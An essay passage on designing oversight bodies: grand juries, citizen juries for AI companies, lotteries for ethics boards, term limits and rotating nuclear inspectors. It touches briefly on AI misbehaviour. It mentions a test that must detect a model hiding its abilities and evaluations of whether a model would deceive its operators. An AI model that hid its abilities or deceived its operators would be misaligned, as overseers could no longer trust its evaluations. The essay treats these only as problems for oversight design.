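The time required and the low pay explain much of the shortage. *Reform of California Grand Jury Statutes* (Kelso and Vitiello, 2001) called the $10 a day that state law then provided unacceptably low. Orange County paid $50 a day in 2002 for what amounted to a full-time job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Real-World Grand Jury?*. Its court had advertised in Spanish- and Vietnamese-language newspapers, yet the new jury's average age was still 62. The hospital auditor who taught herself statistics would meet every formal requirement for a grand jury, but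 she would probably have to give up a year's salary to serve. She could much more easily have spared three weekends for the Snohomish assembly.

Many retired people have experience that is useful for oversight, and few need to please a future employer, which was part of Bagg's reason for using ordinary citizens. But a jury of mostly retired people may miss problems that mainly affect the young, and a court cannot claim that such a jury represents the county.

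### How good the investigations are

Grand juries must look into the jails and state prisons in their county, so Adeleye and colleagues could compare how different juries did the same job. They read about 150 annual reports from 15 counties. They also found 25 lawsuits over jail conditions in nine of those counties and checked whether the juries of the previous two years had noticed the problems that led to each lawsuit.

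Some juries sternly criticized their sheriffs, while others were "naïve cheerleaders for failing facilities". Very few mentioned the lawsuits, even when prisoners were suing the jail that the jurors were inspecting. Mendocino County's juries published no jail inspections in the last four years of the study. A prisoner died there in 2014, and the county later paid $5 million to settle the case.

Lawsuits are an imperfect way to measure this. If a jury's warning leads a sheriff to fix a problem and nobody sues, the jury's success isn't counted. Adeleye and colleagues left out a few cases that an inspection could not reasonably have detected, but visiting jurors might also have missed some of the problems in the remaining cases.

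The juries most often criticized jails for being dilapidated, overcrowded and understaffed. Sheriffs had little reason to object, since they controlled neither the building budget nor the number of prisoners, and the criticism could help them ask for more money. Adeleye and colleagues suspect that jailers themselves pointed out many of these faults during the jurors' short visits. Landa and Pevnick would expect this from newcomers who depend on permanent officials.

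Bagg could reply that these juries had the kind of open-ended task he warns against. The law required them to examine a jail's "condition and management". Their checklists listed what to inspect but not the standard each item should meet, and no advocate for the prisoners was there to contradict the sheriff. His design might have avoided some of their mistakes, but the record of California's juries cannot show that it would have.

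The juries also varied in how hard they worked. One Los Angeles jury carried out 138 inspections in a year, compared with 56 by a jury five years earlier. Members serve for only a year and must base their findings on evidence they have received themselves, so a new jury cannot simply finish its predecessor's investigation.

In a survey of California's county counsel published in 2002, 56% of respondents thought jurors had the interviewing and writing skills they needed, and 35% thought they did not. County counsel are not neutral, because they are the lawyers who advise the agencies under investigation. But former jurors have complained too. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Question Role* reported that most of the more than 50 officials and former jurors interviewed thought juries often lacked the necessary skills or resources.

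A poor investigation can also harm innocent people. San Diego's 1998–99 grand jury accused the mayor, Susan Golding, of misconduct over a ballot measure on a baseball stadium without obtaining evidence from her. Kelso and Vitiello call the accusation groundless and say it destroyed her political career. They wanted jurors to practise interviews and report-writing in realistic exercises. A week of such training for all the state's roughly 1,100 grand jurors would have cost a little over $1 million a year, much less than Mendocino County paid over one death.

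### What happens to the recommendations

The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2023) reviewed the responses to its 2021–22 reports. Agencies said they had carried out the recommendation or would do so in 54% of responses, agreed to consider it further in 32%, and rejected it in 14%. Most of the rejections concerned a single report on affordable housing.

The Pajaronian's *Santa Cruz County Grand Jury* points out that the law does not make agencies keep their promises, though later juries sometimes check whether they have. The Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury followed up four years of reports and found that local governments had fulfilled most of their commitments, but it relied on the agencies' word for at least some of this finding. One recommendation was for the county's water agency to find ways to speed up funding for earthquake protection by the end of 2019. The jury listed this recommendation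 as implemented because the agency had acknowledged it, although the agency was still studying its options.

San Francisco has a better system because a permanent office can keep following up after the jurors finish their terms. The Controller's Office tracks the recommendations of the three most recent juries and reports whether agencies have carried them out, are still working on them, need to study them further or have abandoned them.

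None of these figures measures how much difference the juries made, because agencies might have done some of the same things anyway. A jury can also get a high acceptance rate by asking for little. Lookout Santa Cruz reported that the county's 2024–25 jury had turned from criticising public agencies to praising them for improvements in areas including cybersecurity and jails. The praise may well have been deserved, but residents can't easily tell whether the agencies did well or the jury was too easily impressed.

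### A jury for AI companies and their regulators

A jury could do similar work on AI by deciding whether a company had followed its own published safety commitments. Suppose a company promises to stop security tests if an AI agent damages a computer system during one, and not to resume them until it knows the cause. If an agent crashes a server on Monday and the tests resume on Thursday, the jury would have to decide whether the company had found the cause by then. Jurors would need to see messages and records from those three days and question the engineers, but they would not have to decide whether the test was a good idea.

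A legislature should set up the jury, because a jury created by the company would have only the company's consent behind it. Courts could summon people at random instead of waiting for volunteers, use quotas as citizens' assemblies do, and replace the jurors' wages for about three weeks. The hospital auditor could then afford to serve. Her experience checking people's accounts of what they did against the records would be more useful here than a doctorate in machine learning.

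AI juries should hear cases that others bring, rather than choose their own subjects as grand juries do. A regulator, an employee or an outside group could bring a case, a judge would dismiss groundless ones, and serious incidents could go to a jury automatically. Engineers and lawyers employed by the court would gather the evidence, using subpoenas if necessary. One advocate would argue for the company and another, at public expense, would argue against it, because otherwise the company would usually have much better lawyers. The court's staff should also give jurors a file of earlier incidents and lawsuits, since the grand juries that inspected jails often seemed unaware of them.

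The jury could find that the company had kept its commitment, had broken it, or had written it too vaguely for anyone to tell. Before publication, the company and any employees the jury criticised would have a chance to reply, which might have helped San Diego's mayor. The company would then have 60 days to say what it would change, and the regulator would decide on any penalty and give its reasons. The jury would have real power because the specialists could not overrule its finding about what happened. But only the regulator, which elected politicians can control, could issue orders.

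Juries could also examine regulators, which is closer to what Bagg had in mind. In the EU, for example, the AI Office can close an alert from its scientific panel without giving reasons. A jury could ask whether officials had examined the alert properly or closed it to please the company involved. Panel members who want another term may hesitate to ask this, but jurors would not be seeking reappointment.

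If juries hold companies to their promises, companies have a reason to promise less. The law would therefore have to require certain commitments, such as a stated rule for when testing must stop. Even then, a company could keep every promise and still release a dangerous model. Legislators, perhaps with advice from a citizens' assembly, should decide whether the promises are strict enough.

### What would be harder than inspecting a jail

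An AI jury would need to see more sensitive evidence than a grand jury usually does. A company's records might describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, or methods that a rival or a foreign government would like to copy. California's experience suggests that the law can bind ordinary people to secrecy, but county records are of little interest to spies. For the most sensitive cases, jurors might need security clearance. The checks can take months, and they could exclude people with debts or close relatives abroad, which would make the jury less representative.

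Jurors would not need clearance for every case. They could read the records in a secure room after a judge had removed details that did not affect the question they were deciding. To decide whether a company restarted its tests too soon, for example, they would need to know when its engineers understood the flaw, but not how to exploit it. The company should not decide what to remove, because it could hide embarrassing evidence. The public would still see only part of the evidence, so Lafont's objection to trusting strangers would apply here too.

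The jury would also depend heavily on the people who explained the evidence. Jurors can see that a jail's roof leaks, but they may not understand a log of an AI agent's actions until someone explains it. The people who understand the log best usually work for the company. The court's own engineers may have worked there too, or hope to, and they would stay from one case to the next while the jurors left. It would help to let both advocates challenge the engineers' account, and to have a power to order an independent repeat of a test. But two opposing experts who trained at the same company might overlook the same flaw.

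The jury would be most reliable on the kinds of questions trial jurors already answer, such as who knew about a danger, when they knew, and what they had promised to do about it. If a case depended on whether a test could detect a model that was hiding its abilities, jurors would mostly be choosing which expert to believe, and it would be better to send that question to specialists.

The process would also be slow. Even if the hearing took only three weeks, gathering the evidence could take months, and by then the company might have replaced the model and rewritten its commitments. The jury would have to apply the commitments in force when the company acted. It could not stop a dangerous test, so officials would still need emergency powers. But executives deciding whether to restart a test after a crash would know that a jury might later read their messages, which would give them a reason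 to find the cause first.

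## Drawing lots among qualified candidates

Randomly chosen jurors are hard to influence in advance, but they struggle when a case depends on which expert to believe. A qualified lottery, which draws only from candidates who have passed a test, is meant to select people who have expertise and are still hard to influence in advance.

### Conti and Seele's proposal for AI ethics boards

In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele (2023) propose choosing AI ethics boards by drawing lots among qualified candidates. Companies and public bodies set up many such boards after a run of AI scandals, and some turned out to be only for show, which critics call ethicswashing. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver makes a similar complaint about ethics schemes led by the AI industry.

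Much of the problem lies in who picks the members. A company's directors can appoint the first ones, as happened at Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police. After that, the sitting members usually choose the new ones. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) favours this because a company that kept making the appointments could gradually steer the board. But the sitting members would still owe their own seats to the company, or to someone who did. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a company is unlikely to appoint its fiercest critic, and a critic who hopes for a seat has a reason to soften their criticism.

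Conti and Seele object that the usual remedies still leave governance to experts at the top. They propose a two-step "qualified informed lottery", which combines choosing board members by lot with deliberation in a citizens' assembly that includes the people affected. They expect it to reduce the industry's influence, make boards harder to use for show, and give the public more reason to accept boards' decisions.

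Drawing lots could reduce a company's influence over who sits on a board. Suppose 200 people are qualified for a ten-member board, and the company would be comfortable with only 20 of them. If the company appoints the board, it can fill every seat from those 20. If it has to draw lots among all 200, the board will include an average of one of the 20, and the chance that they form a majority is less than one in 10,000. Candidates also have less reason to please the company, because once they have qualified, its opinion of them doesn't affect whether they are chosen.

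*The rationality of qualified lotteries* (Frey, Osterloh and Rost, 2023) argues more generally that lotteries can improve decisions by making the people chosen more diverse and by reducing bias and noise. For example, if selectors favor graduates of famous universities, that bias can affect who qualifies but not which of the qualified candidates get seats.

### Whoever sets the bar keeps much of the power

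A draw can't correct a bias in the pool. If a company requires five years' experience of training advanced models, everyone in the pool, and therefore everyone on the board, will have worked in the industry. A milder bias carries through in proportion. California's grand juries, for example, are short of younger members because too few younger people apply.

The lottery could even make matters worse, because nobody has to defend the result. When a company appoints a board full of its former employees, people can ask why it chose them. If it draws a similar board by lot, it can blame luck, even though its own criteria for candidates made that result almost certain.

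Powerful families had been getting their own candidates made professors at the University of Basel, so a law of 1718 introduced a lottery, which Berger, Osterloh and colleagues describe in *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020). The university's governing body first decided which candidates were eligible. If there were two or three, the professors chose between them by lot. If there were more, the professors were divided by lot into three groups, each group proposed one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw selected one of the three. A family that wanted to bribe the professors could not know in advance which of them would be in which group. But if it controlled the governing body, it could still have had rival candidates declared ineligible.

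A Swiss proposal raised the same difficulty. Campaigners wanted to draw federal judges by lot from candidates approved by an expert committee. They thought that election by parliament, the existing system, made judges too dependent on political parties. However, the government would have appointed the committee. Voters rejected the proposal in 2021 by about two to one.

The fewer candidates qualify for the lottery, the more power the selectors have over who serves. If 41 candidates qualify for 40 seats, the selectors have in effect appointed the board, whereas if 2,000 qualify, they have excluded only the weakest. The rules for an AI board could therefore require at least, say, five qualified candidates for every seat. The organisers could also publish the criteria before applications open and let rejected applicants appeal.

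It would help most if the company did not set the criteria itself. A legislature could set them, perhaps after a citizens' assembly had discussed what qualities overseers need, and an independent examiner could apply them. An exam that anyone may take is also easier to check than a panel's impression of someone's character. The hospital auditor who taught herself statistics might well pass a test on finding errors in a safety evaluation, and would then have the same chance of a seat as a famous professor. When Florence combined screening with a lottery in the 1490s, the pool of possible magistrates grew from about 200 members of the richest families to about 3,200 citizens. The lottery gave these citizens equal chances, but they first needed a rule that let them into the pool.

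### What the draw costs in competence

The most common objection is that a lottery passes over the best people. Rost, Osterloh and colleagues (2021) expect most readers of *Mit Losglück zum Manager*, their German article on choosing managers by lot, to think that a lottery would pick lucky fools instead. They reject this, but passing over higher-scoring candidates usually lowers the expected quality of those chosen. With a few assumptions, we can estimate by how much.

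The UN panel had roughly 2,600 candidates for 40 seats. If selectors had given each candidate a score, they could have appointed the 40 highest scorers, or set a bar that 400 people passed and drawn 40 of them by lot. The figure of 400 is invented, since the UN held no lottery.

Assume first that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It is convenient to measure them in standard deviations above the average applicant. (About 84% of people fall below one standard deviation above the average, and about 98% fall below two.) The average score of everyone above a cutoff is then

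average score = height of the bell curve at the cutoff ÷ share of applicants above it.

The top 40 are 1.54% of the applicants, so the cutoff is about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve's height there is 0.0387, so their average score is 0.0387 ÷ 0.0154, or about 2.5. The top 400 are 15.4% of the applicants, with a cutoff of 1.02 and a height of 0.237, so their average is about 1.5. Forty people drawn at random from those 400 will also average about 1.5, with some variation due to chance.

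These are only scores, and what matters is ability. The correlation between the two, *r*, is 1 if scores predict ability perfectly and 0 if they don't predict it at all. Assume that ability is also normally distributed, and that its relation to scores is equally strong among weak and strong candidates. Someone's expected ability is then *r* times their score. For high scorers this is lower than the score, because they tend to be lucky as well as able, and luck such as getting an interviewer who liked them will not help them do the job. The top 40 have an average ability of about 2.5*r*, and the drawn group about 1.5*r*.

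| Correlation (*r*) | Top 40 | 40 drawn from 400 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A lottery loses the most ability when the selectors are good at their job. When *r* is 0.5, the average top scorer is abler than about 90% of applicants, and the average member drawn by lot is abler than about 78%, which is a real loss. When *r* is 0.2, the figures are 69% and 62%, and a board might gladly accept that difference in return for less favouritism.

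A higher bar reduces the loss from using a lottery. If only 100 candidates passed, the loss at a correlation of 0.5 would fall from about 0.5 to less than 0.2, but the selectors would have more control over who got in.

Nobody knows how closely selectors' assessments of AI overseers would match their later performance, and the answer probably differs between the qualities overseers need. Selectors can give candidates a safety evaluation with planted errors and count how many they find, which should predict fairly well how they will do at similar work. It is much harder to predict who will stand up to a chief executive in three years. A board could therefore set a demanding test of technical skill and draw lots among those who pass, since selectors may not be able to judge courage well. Some research funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation,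 already award some grants partly by lot.

Errors in the other assumptions could make the actual loss smaller or larger. It would be smaller if scores separate hopeless candidates from good ones but not good from excellent. But averages can also hide a serious loss. If only one applicant would have noticed a fatal flaw in a company's tests, a draw of 40 from 400 has a 90% chance of leaving that person out. The calculation also treats ability as a single quantity and ignores how members complement each other, although the 40 top scorers might share the same training and blind spots. The UN would not have taken the top 40 anyway, because it had to balance its list by region and gender.

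### Experiments on leaders chosen by lot

The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way however they got their seats, which Berger and colleagues doubt. They suspect that winning a contest reinforces overconfident people's high opinion of themselves and makes them more willing to abuse their power, while being chosen by lot reminds them that they were lucky.

To test this, they put 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became leader. In another third, the computer drew the leader at random from all six members, and in the rest it drew one of the top three, a procedure modelled on Basel's. Each leader then divided real money, and the other members had no say. A leader could give everyone 210 units, or take slightly more than the others. In the two selfish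 options, the leader kept 270 and left the others 130 each, or kept 370 and left them 10 each. Both greatly reduced the total, so the other members together lost far more than the leader gained.

Berger and colleagues counted leaders as overconfident if they overestimated their own scores. Among these leaders, 11 of 28 chose a selfish option after winning the contest, compared with 3 of 25 after the draw from the top three and 6 of 17 after a fully random draw. The researchers told a separate group of 168 people how well leaders had scored, and these people very rarely thought that a selfish split was appropriate. That counts against the idea that contest winners had earned a bigger share.

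The result looks much less impressive once the other leaders are included.

| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices, overconfident leaders | Selfish choices, other leaders | Selfish choices, all leaders | Leaders' average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 | 15.5 |
| Draw from top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 | 12.1 |
| Draw from all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 | 11.8 |

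Leaders who were not overconfident behaved more selfishly after the draw from three, which almost cancelled the improvement among overconfident leaders. Berger and colleagues report this pattern but say it falls outside their question, because by their definition only overconfident people can show hubris. An organisation that adopts a lottery will get both kinds of leader, though. In this experiment, its leaders would have been only slightly more honest overall and would have answered about three fewer questions correctly.

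The way the experiment sorted leaders is also a problem, because students estimated their scores after learning whether they had become leader. Someone who has just heard that she came top of her group may well raise her estimate. The overconfident leaders in one condition may therefore have been different sorts of people from those in another, as well as having been selected differently.

An older study found that choosing leaders at random benefited whole groups. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) gave small groups a survival exercise. In one version, as Martin (2003) recounts, members had to imagine that their minibus had overturned in the desert and decide which items would be most useful. Some groups got a random leader, some chose one informally, and others were led by the top scorer on a leadership questionnaire. Groups with a random leader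 did best, though their members thought their group was less effective. In a second experiment, groups with a random leader also did better than groups with no appointed leader. According to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, the "random" leader was whoever came first in a list, such as surnames in alphabetical order. This is close enough to chance, since a person's surname has little to do with their skill at the task.

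Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders who win their position may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of common purpose. That is plausible for strangers working together for an hour, but it is less clearly a problem on a safety board, where members have months to learn what a leader is good at. Members of groups with randomly chosen leaders also stuck more closely to the group's decision, which helps people stranded in a desert but could be dangerous on a board that needs someone to keep objecting.

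Laboratory groups resemble oversight boards only loosely. The Zurich leaders held power for a few minutes and never had to explain themselves to anyone. Overseers share power with colleagues for years, have reputations to maintain, and do not usually divide money between themselves and the people they protect. Both studies are also about leaders, so they are more relevant to how a board picks its chair than to how it picks its members. Drawing the chair by lot from the sitting members would at least be easy to try.

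### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India offers better evidence on overseers, although it used a lottery to decide whom they would inspect, not who would get the job. Many factories in Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

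For two years, the researchers changed the arrangement for some factories and compared them with others that kept the old system. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated some measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer factories passed when they should have failed. The factories also cut their pollution, which suggests they had been polluting partly because they could count on a favourable report.

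The factories in the trial got random assignment, the common pool and repeat measurements together, so it is difficult to tell which change had the most effect. Random assignment stopped factories from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but by itself it would not stop a factory from bribing whichever auditor arrived. The common pool prevented factories from withholding the fee. Repeat measurements made false reports riskier and might have improved honesty even if factories had gone on choosing their auditors. The bonus for accuracy came later, but auditors also had another year's experience by then, so its effect is hard to isolate too.

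AI developers often choose which outside organisations test their models and agree the terms with them, much as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators, draw one by lot for each major model, and pay them from a levy on all developers. It should also adopt the other measures tried in Gujarat. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement there, assigning evaluators by lot without checking their results might achieve very little. The regulator could have a second team repeat a sample of the tests on the same model, without telling the first team which ones.

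This would be harder than auditing factories for two reasons. First, a technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas evaluators disagree about how to test whether a model would deceive its operators. Two honest teams might get different results, and the regulator can't award a bonus for accuracy without an accepted right answer. Second, few organisations can test the most advanced models. If only three were on the list, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them, for example by hinting at future contracts or jobs. The regulator would need to forbid such contracts and spend some of the levy on training new evaluators.

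### How Venice elected its doge

Venice used lotteries to choose the people who would choose. The city's head of state, the doge, held office for life, so its great families had every reason to try to fix the vote. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, electors went through ten rounds:

1. A draw picked 30 members of the Great Council, and a second draw reduced them to 9.
2. The 9 elected 40 people, and a draw reduced those to 12.
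3. The 12 elected 25, and a draw reduced those to 9.
4. The 9 elected 45, and a draw reduced those to 11.
5. The 11 elected 41, who elected the doge.

The draws discouraged bribery because nobody could know who would survive the next round. The votes between draws let electors exclude unsuitable people. These votes required more than a bare majority, so a small faction that got lucky in one draw could not easily fill the next group with its friends. Unlike Basel, Venice filled the office itself by vote rather than by lot, and at least 25 of the 41 final electors had to agree on one man.

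Berger and colleagues cite a comparison between Venice and Genoa, which adopted partly random selection much later. Genoa suffered repeated civil wars between its clans, while Venice was stable for centuries. The lottery may have helped, but the cities differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much. The lottery also didn't open the office to ordinary people. Only members of the Great Council could take part, and from 1297 membership was largely hereditary. The procedure protected Venice's noble families from one another, and the rest of the city had no say. An AI board that drew lots only among the leading companies' favourite experts would similarly protect those companies from one another and give the public no say.

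### Letting a random jury elect the expert

A modern version could be simpler and draw its electors from everyone. In an election by jury, organisers draw perhaps a hundred residents by lot and pay them to spend several days hearing and questioning the candidates. The jurors then elect one of the candidates as overseer by secret ballot. This reverses the qualified lottery, which screens candidates first and then draws the overseer by lot.

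A jury drawn by lot to choose the overseers would avoid some of the problems of ICANN's worldwide vote. Employers could not tell their staff to register, because nobody can volunteer for the jury. Jurors would have more reason than ordinary voters to study the candidates, since each has one of only a hundred votes and is paid to pay attention. They also have no company to please. The hospital auditor could help choose an overseer this way, even if she might never become one.

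The main doubt is whether jurors can recognise expertise they lack. A commenter on *Austria's Climate Citizen Council* (2022), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, asks why anyone assumes that randomly selected citizens could identify expert witnesses in a balanced and well-informed way, when most know little about a topic beyond what the media tell them. The same doubt applies to choosing an expert for office. Jurors might rely on the organisers' advice, which would give the organisers much of the power, or they might prefer the candidate who explains things most fluently.

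Rival candidates would help with this, because each has a reason to point out the others' mistakes and their shares in AI companies. Still, combining the methods would be safer. Candidates would first pass a technical examination set by an independent body. Jurors would then judge what the examination cannot measure, such as how much risk a candidate would let a company impose on the public and whether she had ever stopped a project her employer wanted. Whoever set the examination would again have some power over the result, but less than a selection committee has, because the jury would make the final choice and the candidates' records would be public.

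A jury that elects an overseer disbands after the vote, so she never has to face it again. Organisers could draw a new jury at the end of her term. She would explain her decisions, critics could reply, and the jurors would decide whether she deserved another term. The jurors would have time to judge her record, as voters at large rarely do, but she would also have a reason to avoid unpopular decisions as the hearing approached.

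## Rotation in office: ancient Athens and modern term limits

An overseer who cannot serve another term need not worry about a renewal hearing, but she must leave just as she is getting good at the job. Ancient Athens had this problem for most of two centuries because nearly all its officials had to step down after a year. The exceptions were a few jobs in which inexperience could be disastrous.

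### What Athens rotated and what it did not

Any adult male citizen could attend the Athenian assembly, which decided on war, taxes and much else. A Council of 500 prepared its agenda and supervised other officials. The Athenians chose the councillors by lot every year, fifty from each of their ten tribes, according to *The Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle or possibly one of his students. Nobody could serve on the council more than twice in his life. Each tribe's fifty councillors ran daily business for about five weeks of the year. Every day they chose a new chairman by lot, who kept the state seal and the keys to the treasury until the next evening and could not hold the job again.

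Citizens filled most other civilian posts by lot, but they elected the military treasurer, the managers of a public fund for festivals, the superintendent of springs and all military officers. A bad general or a failed water supply could do great harm within a year. The ten generals could stand for re-election as often as they liked. According to Plutarch, Pericles held the post for fifteen years in a row.

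Before taking office, an official had to pass a scrutiny, called *dokimasia*. The examiners asked who his parents were, whether he treated them well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. They did not test his skill. At the end of his term he faced an audit, called *euthyna*. Accountants checked any public money he had handled, and a second board heard other complaints, which it could dismiss or send to court. The orator Aeschines says that an official could not leave the country or give away his property until he had passed his audit.

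These audits meet Bovens's definition of accountability without requiring re-election. The assembly also judged generals during their terms. In 406 BC it condemned eight of them to death for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors after a battle they had won, and the Athenians soon regretted it.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that democrats saw ruling and being ruled in turn as part of liberty. A man who will soon have to live under his successors has some reason to govern moderately. Aristotle thought it would be better, where possible, for the same people always to rule, just as the same people always make the shoes, but he recommended taking turns where citizens are equals and nobody has a claim to rule permanently.

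Most people in Athens never held office. Women, slaves and resident foreigners were ineligible, and councillors had to be at least thirty. Publicly owned slaves kept many of the city's records, so yearly rotation depended partly on the experience of people who could not hold office themselves.

### How many people get a turn

Over thirty years the council had 15,000 places to fill. Even if every councillor served twice, 7,500 different men must have served. Historians usually put the number of adult male citizens in the fourth century BC at between 20,000 and 30,000, so a citizen who lived to old age had a good chance of serving. Aristotle also describes an older, stricter rule that nobody could hold an office twice until everyone else had held it once. Many historians doubt that this rule ever existed.

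An AI panel has far fewer seats and far more people who might want one. The number of people it can reach is

people who serve = seats × years ÷ years each person serves.

A panel of 40 with three-year terms and no renewal would seat 400 people in thirty years (40 × 30 ÷ 3). Within a profession, that can give each person a real chance of serving. If the 2,600 or so candidates for the UN panel were the only people ever interested, about 15% of them would eventually serve, compared with 1.5% in a single round. But 400 is only one in 20 million of the world's eight billion people. Giving even 1% of them a turn within thirty years would take eight million seats.

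Rotation alone also doesn't change who qualifies. The hospital auditor who taught herself statistics could apply ten times instead of once, but she would be rejected each time if the selectors always wanted a professor.

Learning the job takes time, and everyone who gets a seat has to do it. The table assumes 40 seats and no renewal.

| Length of term | People who serve in 30 years | Share of service spent learning, if it takes one year | Share if it takes two years |
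|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,200 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 years | 400 | 33% | 67% |
| 6 years | 200 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 years | 120 | 10% | 20% |

The 40 seats provide 1,200 years of service, however long the terms are. If the job takes a year to learn, each additional person who serves spends one of those years learning it. This somewhat overstates the loss, since beginners still do some useful work and may notice things their colleagues have stopped seeing.

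### What happened when American states limited terms

In the early 1990s, 21 American states limited how long legislators could serve. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens. Carey, Niemi and colleagues, in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that the limits had made almost no difference to the kinds of people who won seats. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that limits help nontraditional candidates to run. Limits do create more open seats, but women and ethnic minorities were also gaining seats in states without limits, so comparing all 50 states gives better evidence than counting newcomers where limits applied.

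The limits had a clearer effect on who held power. In Carey and colleagues' survey, influence had moved from legislatures to governors and the state bureaucracy. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* gives two reasons. New legislators know less than the officials they are supposed to oversee, and many hope for top posts later. The evidence that legislatures' own staff gained power is weaker. Carey, Niemi and Powell's earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, suggested only that staff had possibly done so. These findings rest mainly on reports from legislators, who may misjudge their own influence. Still, an AI safety board with short terms should expect something similar, because the company's engineers would know the models better than new members did and would still be there after those members left.

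Term limits could make officials worse in two ways: by removing the reward for good work, or by replacing experienced people with beginners. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) measured these effects separately in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states that had allowed governors only one term in a row began to allow two. The researchers compared first-term governors before and after the change. Both groups had won one election, but only the later group could run again, so a difference in their performance should come from the incentive to win another. They also compared governors in a second and final term with those in a first and only term. Neither group could run again, so a difference between them should come from competence.

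| Compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First term, could run again (accountability) | Second term, could not run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 percentage points higher | 0.5 percentage points higher |

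The two effects are about the same size, although the competence effect on growth was small enough to be due to chance. Earlier research had found that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more than others, but that this difference faded over the decades. Alt and colleagues suggest that it faded because, as states relaxed their limits, more of these governors were in a second term, and their greater competence made up for their weaker incentives.

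Low taxes and spending are a debatable measure of good government, since some voters would rather have better schools. Alt and colleagues also could not separate how much of the competence effect comes from governors learning on the job and how much from voters voting out some of the bad ones. An appointed overseer would learn too, but reappointment weeds out bad overseers only if whoever decides on it can recognise them.

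The prospect of two terms may also attract abler candidates for governor. Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall avoided this problem in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (2022) by following the same people over time. Using records on roughly 6,200 state legislators, they compared how each one's work changed in the last term the law allowed with changes among colleagues who could still run again. In their final term, legislators missed about 12.7% of votes instead of 10%, sponsored about 6% fewer bills and did about 8% less committee work. Their political positions did not become noticeably more extreme or more moderate.

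Most of these legislators, then, kept doing most of their work. Some of the decline may not be their doing, since party leaders might give committee posts to members who still face an election. And not all of the lost effort hurts the public. Aidt and Shvets, in *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, found that legislators in seven states brought less state money to their districts once they could not run again. Their voters might be disappointed, but taxpayers elsewhere in the state had less to pay for. The hope of another term makes officials work harder for whoever can grant it, which is good for the public only if those people's interests match the public's.

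Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, reviewed this research and concluded that limits had been neither a panacea nor a disaster.

### Nuclear inspectors who have to move on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses rotation for a different reason, to reduce the risk of capture. Its inspectors used to visit power plants from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site. In 1978 it began stationing resident inspectors at the plants full-time. They live nearby, and the NRC (2022) discourages them from attending social events with plant employees. It also limits how long they may stay at one plant.

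The NRC has changed this limit repeatedly. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, recounts that it began at three years and rose to five in 1981. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984, restored the five-year limit in 1988, and then planned a trial of seven years, partly to save on relocation costs. Safford (2025) reports in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners raised the limit to ten years in September 2025 because the posts were hard to fill. Hanson (2025), a commissioner who voted for the change, had noted that June in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old rule forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. The limit has therefore grown mainly because of costs and recruitment, not because anyone showed that long familiarity with a plant is harmless.

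The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had advised against compulsory moves in 1983. Its report, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, drew on interviews with inspectors, electricity companies and campaign groups. Inspectors generally said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Some added that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in isolated faults they had noticed early on, which led them to deeper problems. Moving would cost an inspector about $7,700 on average, and many did not want to go. When the NRC first reassigned regional inspectors to plants, 17% of its reactor inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5% the year before.

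GAO also reported that the NRC had not found inspectors' objectivity to be a significant problem. This is weak evidence because, as GAO acknowledged, the NRC had only limited ways of testing objectivity. Few reported faults could mean that an inspector has become too trusting or that the plant is well run. A more convincing test would be to send a second inspector to the same plant without telling her what the first had found, much as technicians repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat.

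The NRC also has ways to reduce familiarity without moving anyone permanently. Its current inspection manual, issued in June (NRC 2026), requires residents to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site and allows about three months for an outgoing inspector to hand over to a new one. One resident told GAO that such visits are valuable because inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, and it is hard to know what "clean" means after seeing only one.

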